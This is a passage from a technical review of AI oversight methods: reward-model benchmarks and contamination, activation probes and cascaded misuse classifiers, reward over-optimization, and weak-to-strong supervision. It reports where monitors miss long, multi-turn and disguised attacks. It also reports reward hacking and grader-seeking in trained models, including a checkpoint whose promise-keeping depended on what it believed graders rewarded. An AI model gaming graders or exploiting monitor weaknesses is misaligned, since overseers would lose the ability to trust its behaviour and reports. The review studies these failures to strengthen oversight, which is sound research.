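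The best-documented case of copied prompts is Skywork's first set of 80,000 preference pairs. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Lambert searched the set for runs of at least seven words that also appeared in RewardBench prompts. His counts add up to 673 affected prompts, out of about 3,000 in the benchmark. The affected prompts include 530 in maths and code and 63 tests of refusal. Some matches may be harmless, since a common phrase like "I want you to act as a" is seven words long.

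The prompts probably entered the dataset indirectly. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters had written them for one of the Magpie datasets. Lambert thinks it likely that Meta had trained the model on some of the same prompts and that the model then reproduced them. A developer who uses synthetic data can therefore contaminate a training set without copying a benchmark.

The scores Liu and colleagues reported rose slightly after Skywork removed the 4,957 overlapping pairs, so the copied prompts probably weren't the reason for the models' success. But a search for shared word sequences misses paraphrases, so some overlap may remain.

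Many of these models are also not independent of each other. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A plot of score against size for those 20 models therefore has far fewer than 20 independent points. A small model and a large one may also score alike because they were trained on almost the same preference pairs. That would be relevant to claim 3 if RewardBench were a good benchmark, but gains above about 80% on it often failed to carry over to newer benchmarks.

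Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) looked for signs of overfitting in Skywork's later models. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench include an instruction for the chatbot to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct. Four Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The leading Skywork model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the additional flipped pairs, lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5 to 66.9.

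After the change, the leading model scored lower than the version without the extra 14 million pairs, which reached 70.1. Its advantage may therefore have come from the questions' format. The test has only 154 questions, so its 13.6-point drop amounts to 21 questions, compared with 7 to 9 for the other models. Wang doesn't claim to have proved contamination, which would require access to Skywork's unpublished training data. Wang proposes benchmarks with private test data and clearer labels for models whose developers don't publish their training sets.

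## Monitors that read the internal activations of the model they watch

A larger guard model adds more computation to every message. A probe avoids most of this added computation by reusing activations that the chatbot has already computed.

### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, often several thousand of them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

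$$P(\text{harmful}) = \text{sigmoid}(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b)$$

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the language model. With activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.4, and b = −1, the total is 1.3 and the probability of harm is 79%.

The probe computes a weighted sum of the language model's activations, so it works only if the activations for harmful and harmless texts already fall on different sides of a flat boundary. Most of the ability to distinguish the two therefore comes from the language model.

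*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates the computation needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Producing the activations takes a lot of computation, but the chatbot has to do that anyway to write its answer.

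A probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine the scores into one verdict. Averaging them works badly on long texts, because 20 harmful tokens hardly change the average over 20,000 tokens. One alternative is a moving average, in which each new value is the average of the current token's score and the previous value. The highest value becomes the score for the whole text. The monitor can update this moving average while the chatbot is writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

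### Scaling laws for probes

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how a probe's accuracy depends on the size of the watched model and the number of labels. Most public safety datasets were too easy for this measurement. On seven of the 14 they examined most closely, a probe reached an AUC of 0.90 or more with only 32 labels.

They built six new datasets, each with up to a million examples, from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin asks the same about stage money. The six tasks are to recognise:

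- false statements
- agreement with a user's false claim
- content that violates a given policy clause
- harmful requests
- harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts
- harmful requests inside documents, emails or other data that an AI agent processes

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models (models not trained as chatbots) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten training set sizes, from 32 to 1,000,000 labels. One type of probe used the last token at a single layer, and the other used every token at every layer, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5, and an error of 0.10 means a harmful text scores below a harmless one in 10% of random pairs.

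The first law describes the lowest error a probe can reach with plenty of labels:

$$E_{\min}(N) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

N is the size of the watched model in billions of parameters. For all-layer probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size cuts the lowest error by about 14%. In the other families, the cut ranges from 7% to 24%.

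The second law describes how quickly the error approaches that minimum as the number of labels, D, grows:

$$E(N,D) = E_{\min}(N) + \big(0.5 - E_{\min}(N)\big)\times\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction at the end is how much of the gap between guessing and the minimum remains. For the same probes, B is 3,427. Because D is multiplied by √N, each label helps more on a larger model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to close half the gap, and the largest needed about 240.

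The table shows how many labels the all-layer probes needed in practice to reach an error of 0.10. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Task | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with false claims | – | 3,000 | 780 |
| Harmful requests in an agent's data | – | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violations | – | 220,000 | 88,000 |
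| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | – | – | 20,000 |
| False statements | – | – | 2,900 |

### Trading labels against size

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels for training a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.62 billion parameters, to detect false statements. The lowest reachable error is 0.147/7.62^0.216, or 0.095. The fraction of the gap between 0.5 and this error that remains is 3,427/(3,427 + 10,000 × √7.62), or 0.11. The predicted error is 0.095 + 0.11 × (0.5 − 0.095), or 0.140.

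Doubling the labels lowers the prediction to 0.118. Keeping 10,000 labels and moving to the 14-billion-parameter model lowers it to 0.116, so the two options help about equally. But to reach 0.10, the smaller model needs about 95,000 labels and the larger one about 20,000. No number of labels would get the smaller model below 0.095.

The larger model actually needed 17,000 labels to reach 0.10, close to the prediction. The smaller one didn't reach it with a million. A small error in the law greatly changes the predicted number of labels when the target is near the minimum, so a developer shouldn't rely on the law for such targets.

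Wu and Wei also tested whether laws fitted to the smallest models in a family, at least three of them, could predict the error of the next larger model. With a million labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Across all numbers of labels, only 47% were within 0.02.

A miss of 0.02 also matters, because most of the measured errors were below 0.10. A fairer baseline is to assume that the next model will have the same error as the last one. That assumption came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law.

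The laws also gave the correct choice between more labels and a larger model in 33 of 45 cases, with resource use measured as parameters multiplied by labels. The additive scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, refitted to the same data, gave the correct choice in only 17, probably because it can't represent the greater value of labels on larger models.

That cost measure leaves out the price of labels, and developers rarely choose a chatbot's size to suit its monitor. So the laws are probably more useful for estimating how many labels the next chatbot's probe will need.

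Claim 3 treats the size of the probe and the size of the watched model as one thing, but their effects differed in these results. Making the probe larger hardly helped. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with small neural networks, the average AUC over 13 models changed by less than 0.005. Making the watched model larger helped on every task and in every family. The experiment shows the effect of adding labels but not of curating them, because it didn't compare careful labels with careless ones.

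### Retraining one layer

A developer can also reuse most of the chatbot's computation and retrain only its last layer as a classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with probes and with separate classifiers. The comparison used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless.

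The separate classifiers came in five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest was the same size as the watched model, and the others took about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute to run. The researchers tested every monitor on about 6,500 harmful prompts, many from people who had tried to get past other classifiers, and measured recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The moving-average probe performed better than the 2% classifier and worse than the 9% one, and it needed almost no extra compute. The single retrained layer performed about as well as the 25% classifier. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further.

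On validation data, which resembled the training data, the single retrained layer had a similar loss to much smaller classifiers, but it did far better on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger underlying model helps the classifier generalise to unfamiliar prompts. Anthropic's experiment with five classifier sizes is consistent with this, since larger input classifiers lost less recall on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A developer who judged these monitors only on familiar data would underrate the ones built on large models.

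The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the small classifiers, because longer pre-training or distillation could have improved them. More importantly, nobody attacked these detectors directly. The people who wrote the test attacks were targeting other models and had no access to the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

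### A probe first, then a larger classifier

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The cost per message is

$$\text{total cost} = c_1 + f \times c_2,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of messages that the first stage passes on. If the first stage costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of messages, the cascade costs about 5.5% as much as running the second stage on everything.

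*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a monitor Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of their training data, and more examples didn't improve it. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

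The probe and the Haiku classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Combining their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, so the final system uses both. When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the verdict is based 55% on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. An exchange classifier judges each answer together with the request. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

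| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The often-quoted 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate input and output classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Only part of the saving comes from the probe, because newer models and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to about a third.

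Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the earlier ones. If serious vulnerabilities turned up at the same rate as in the oldest system, testers would still find at most one in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

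The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one exchange in 10,000 sought help with such weapons, at most a fifth of the flags would be correct.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short texts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes Gemini models that were simply told to classify each request. The last column is an average that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

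| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 0.6% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| New probe design | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
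| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The simple linear probe missed almost every attack in long texts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Training on suitable data fixed this, and so did redesigning the probe to take weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keep the highest. Changing the data and changing the probe worked about equally well, though the change to the probe was in its structure, not its size.

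The probes use activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the last two probe rows and the Flash row compare two ways of using the same model. Asking Flash directly was more accurate on multi-turn and disguised attacks, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe. A cascade that consulted Flash only when the probe was uncertain had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their margins of error overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

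These findings helped Google deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Monitors in use in 2026

Anthropic now uses the same kind of cascade for cybersecurity. In Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a probe screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier, according to the security company NeuralTrust.

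Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that the system adds a short instruction after each answer, and Claude then writes a brief report on whether the request was harmful. This uses the whole model rather than a probe, but it adds little computation because the system reuses its stored computation on the conversation and only has to process the instruction and generate a few words.

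At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated most urgent. These figures measure agreement with another AI model, so they don't count harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the self-assessments improve as Claude improves and have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

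False alarms have been a bigger problem for Anthropic's strongest public models than the 0.05% figure might suggest. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives.

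Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. The classifiers therefore still block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than they would with a less cautious threshold. This is evidence against a strong version of claim 4, because the monitor for a more capable chatbot has to become more accurate to keep false alarms at the same level, even if it needs no more parameters.

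### Dependence on the watched model

A probe can become more accurate because the model it reads has learned more, even if neither the probe nor the model gets larger. Wu and Wei trained the same kind of last-token probe on copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its pre-training. With a million labels, the error in detecting false statements fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 for the finished model.

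This supports claim 4 for a fixed task, because the monitor improves as the developer improves the chatbot. But Wu and Wei used the same test texts for small and large models, so they didn't test whether a probe remains accurate when a stronger model also produces work in which harm is harder to recognise.

Because a probe depends on the model it monitors, a developer needs access to that model's activations and has to retrain the probe for each new model. Predictions also may not carry over from base models to finished chatbots. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the error for all seven chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models tested, by 0.084 on average. The mistake was harmless, since the probes worked better than predicted, but it could lead a developer to collect far more labels than necessary.

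A more serious problem is that the chatbot and its probe may fail together if the chatbot doesn't represent a kind of harm clearly, or if an attack changes its activations. A separate classifier makes that less likely, which is a reason to keep one even when the probe is almost as accurate. In a cascade, though, the separate classifier can help only with exchanges the probe passes to it.

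## Experiments that train a model against a reward model

Most of the tests described so far give an overseer a fixed set of texts to judge. A reward model used in training has a harder task because its scores change what the chatbot writes, so the answers it must score drift away from those it was trained on. It can therefore do well on fixed test pairs and still fail once training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores.

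Training a model too far against a reward model leads to a failure that researchers call over-optimization. The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality people want. Both rise at first, but with more optimization the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls.

### How true quality peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 12 million parameters to pick the highest-scoring of N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which is right. With 100, it picked one that described a tornado and scored almost four times as high. As N grows, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model badly overrates.

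Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

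They optimized in two ways. Best-of-N selects among finished answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases they tracked how far the model's answers had moved from where they started, using the KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the optimized model is to write its answers than the starting model was. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, whatever the reward model. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed

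$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

R is zero for the starting model's average answer. The constant a is the initial gain in quality per step, and b is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). The gold score there is a²/(4b). As an example, two invented proxies both have a = 0.8, with b = 0.4 for the weaker and b = 0.2 for the stronger. The weaker peaks at d = 1 with a gold score of 0.4, and the stronger at d = 2 with 0.8. The table shows their gold scores as N grows.

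| | Best of 6 | Best of 20 | Best of 147 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker proxy (b = 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| Stronger proxy (b = 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

With the weaker proxy, quality peaks when a developer picks the highest-scoring of about six answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 147 gives answers no better than a random one, and picking from 1,000 gives worse ones. Halving b doubles the peak gain over a random answer but requires about 23 times as many answers to reach it.

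For RL, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it is very sensitive to b. In another invented example, with a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.4 to 1.8. RL used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach a given score, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula for overoptimization also fits methods such as DPO. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

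### Effects of reward-model size, data and chatbot size

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. As the number of parameters grew, b fell smoothly under both methods, while a hardly changed under RL. Because every proxy was trained on the same labels, this result counts against claim 3.

Gao and colleagues suggest why size mainly affects b. If the proxy's errors were random noise, optimization would partly select for noise, and only a fixed share of each gain in proxy score would be real. That share would be half if the noise and true quality had equal variance. Such noise lowers a but can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

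More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, though a and b followed less regular trends with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help at all, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot.

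Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, more data can make up for a smaller reward model, at least until the small model stops improving.

The researchers also varied the size of the language model being optimized, comparing 1.2 billion parameters with 6 billion. The larger model started out better and improved less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This mildly supports claim 4, since the stronger model did not exploit the same reward model faster. However, the evidence covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that their laws may not hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate a reward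 model.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the chatbot diverges from its initial version. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula gives

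$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the gain from the fresh data. Gao and colleagues derived it but did not test it.

### How slowly more comparisons help

The 2022 experiment did not produce a formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their formula, the highest true reward a developer can reach grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

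The reasoning is that optimizing against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't support a gain much larger than the gain from picking the best of 2M draws. The safe divergence therefore grows only with log M, and a developer who trains past it risks over-optimizing.

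The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57% for M. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

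Under the formula, the value of curation depends on what is wrong with the data. If curation makes each of 100,000 comparisons worth four ordinary ones, the theoretical limit rises by only about 6%. The theory assumes that label errors are random, so it does not cover the gain from correcting systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

The label noise was also random. About a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choice, with near-ties the most likely to flip, but the growth still followed roughly the same curve. The researchers used 300 comparisons per prompt in every dataset, so the smallest covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from covering more subjects.

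### When benchmark accuracy predicts a better chatbot

A full training experiment for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually choose by benchmark accuracy. This practice was already doubtful in 2024, when *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

Malik and colleagues tested separately whether scores on their successor benchmark predict results in best-of-N sampling and in RL. For best-of-N, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question in tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following, and each of 113 reward models selected one. Reward models with higher benchmark scores selected better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. None of these tests measured safety, so the result does not show that a high safety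 score on the benchmark leads to safer answers.

One experiment used RL to train the same chatbot against each of 17 reward models. The chatbot averaged 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chatbot to about the DPO level. The benchmark scores were therefore useful for identifying poor reward models, but not for ranking the decent ones.

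Some high-scoring reward models did much worse. The chatbot improved far less when it and the reward model started from different models, even if these were fine-tuned versions of the same base. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in RL also reduced the improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model, even in the case of the Skywork-Reward-V2 model that leads their benchmark.

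The reported results are from the best checkpoint of each training run, which is roughly the peak of the curve. Two reward models that look equal by this measure could differ in how soon quality starts to fall, and a developer without a gold standard doesn't know when to stop training.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the weak link between accuracy and RL results. In RL, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The size of the change depends on how far each score is from the average. If a reward model gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking may be perfect, but the chatbot learns very little because the scores are so close. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same ranking with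 gaps 40 times as large.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers. Reward variance measures how far apart its scores are on answers the chatbot is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The same reward model can separate one chatbot's answers well and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the chatbot being trained.

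The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot, again with a large reward model as the gold standard. Five reward models of the same size were trained on the same prompts, but the share of answer pairs that came from the chatbot itself differed for each model. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its scores squeezed closer together and their ranking unchanged. All six used the same overall scale.

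| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the chatbot | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold score. But with longer training, true quality under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more as optimization continues.

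After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow to train against, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, because the result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. This may partly explain why benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results so much better than RL results.

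### Whether curated data delay over-optimization

No published experiment appears to separate the effect of curated preference data on over-optimization from the effect of reward-model size. Such an experiment would train reward models of several sizes on curated and ordinary preference pairs, optimize a chatbot against each, and compare where true quality peaks. Without it, claim 2 remains untested for this use of a reward model.

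The closest results each cover part of the question. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, the noise and the size of the proxy reward model, but they did not curate the data, and they reweighted or selected finished answers instead of training a chatbot. Razin and colleagues held size constant and varied the source of the comparison pairs. Reward models that did well on other models' answers but poorly on the chatbot's own were less effective for training it and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in ways its developers did not intend. This shows that the choice of data affects over-optimization, but not whether better data can make up for a smaller reward model.

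It also means that a developer could select training data by the wrong measure. Someone choosing among the five datasets in the table above by accuracy on standard pairs would pick the one with no answers from the chatbot, which gave the lowest variance. A developer who measured only accuracy would also have missed most of the benefit of Lin and colleagues' filter, which showed up mainly in the trained chatbots.

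### Models that learn what the grader wants

Over-optimization can occur even when a chatbot doesn't know it is being scored, but experiments published in 2026 examine models that do know. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. For example, a model that could cheat on a programming test might choose not to because the grader would probably detect it. This is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its output looks the same as honest work.

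In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished models that seek reward from models that try to please users or the developer. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks which said that graders reward one style of code, while users or the developer prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the two styles. If the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the "grader gap" is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that only tried to please users would show a gap in the other direction, because the grader's preference always conflicts with that of users or the developer.

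They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gaps stayed small when the stories set two other authorities against each other, so the training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to instructions in general.

The same thing happened in one test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, but this made little difference for the early checkpoint. A model like the late checkpoint could pass a safety test only because it guesses that the test rewards honesty.

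To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that another group had trained to hack its rewards. The model's average gap on one style of code was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less for a second, weaker reward hacker. It is less certain whether ordinary RL training usually has this effect, since the main result comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect.

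Such a habit could spread if answers that show it earn more reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. If training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward, the share rises to 0.12/0.52, or 23%, after one round. Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. A trait correlated with good answers became more common even though it did nothing to earn the reward, but a trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

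Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL set-ups. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training is one such pressure, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, while a trick specific to one task doesn't help in the others. With enough variety, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

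This limits what developers of reward models can achieve through curation. If better preference pairs stop a reward model from favouring long answers, those answers no longer get extra reward, and training should stop making them more common. But working out what the grader rewards increases a model's reward under any grader, including one trained on perfectly labelled data.

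## Experiments with an overseer weaker than the model it oversees

Claim 4 is that an overseer doesn't need to grow when the model it oversees grows. Testing this requires a weaker model and a stronger one, with the weaker model either labeling training data for the stronger one or checking its work.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this problem with existing models, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the people. For each task they trained three models:

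- The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels.
- The strong student is a large model fine-tuned on the labels that the weak supervisor gives to new examples.
- The strong ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels.

They then measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

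If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies its supervisor, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0. A student can do better because it has already learned a lot about the task in pre-training, so the weak labels mainly have to specify which task to perform.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the weak labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

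Results were much worse for reward modelling. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

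Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The students' pre-training data probably included human discussions of similar tasks, which won't be true for tasks that no human can do. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people say, so they may imitate human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The study also measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train a chatbot against any of them.

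Even a PGR of 1 would support only part of claim 4. The strong student would serve as the classifier or reward model, so the developer would still be running a large overseer. Only the source of its labels could stay small, which is the reverse of distillation.

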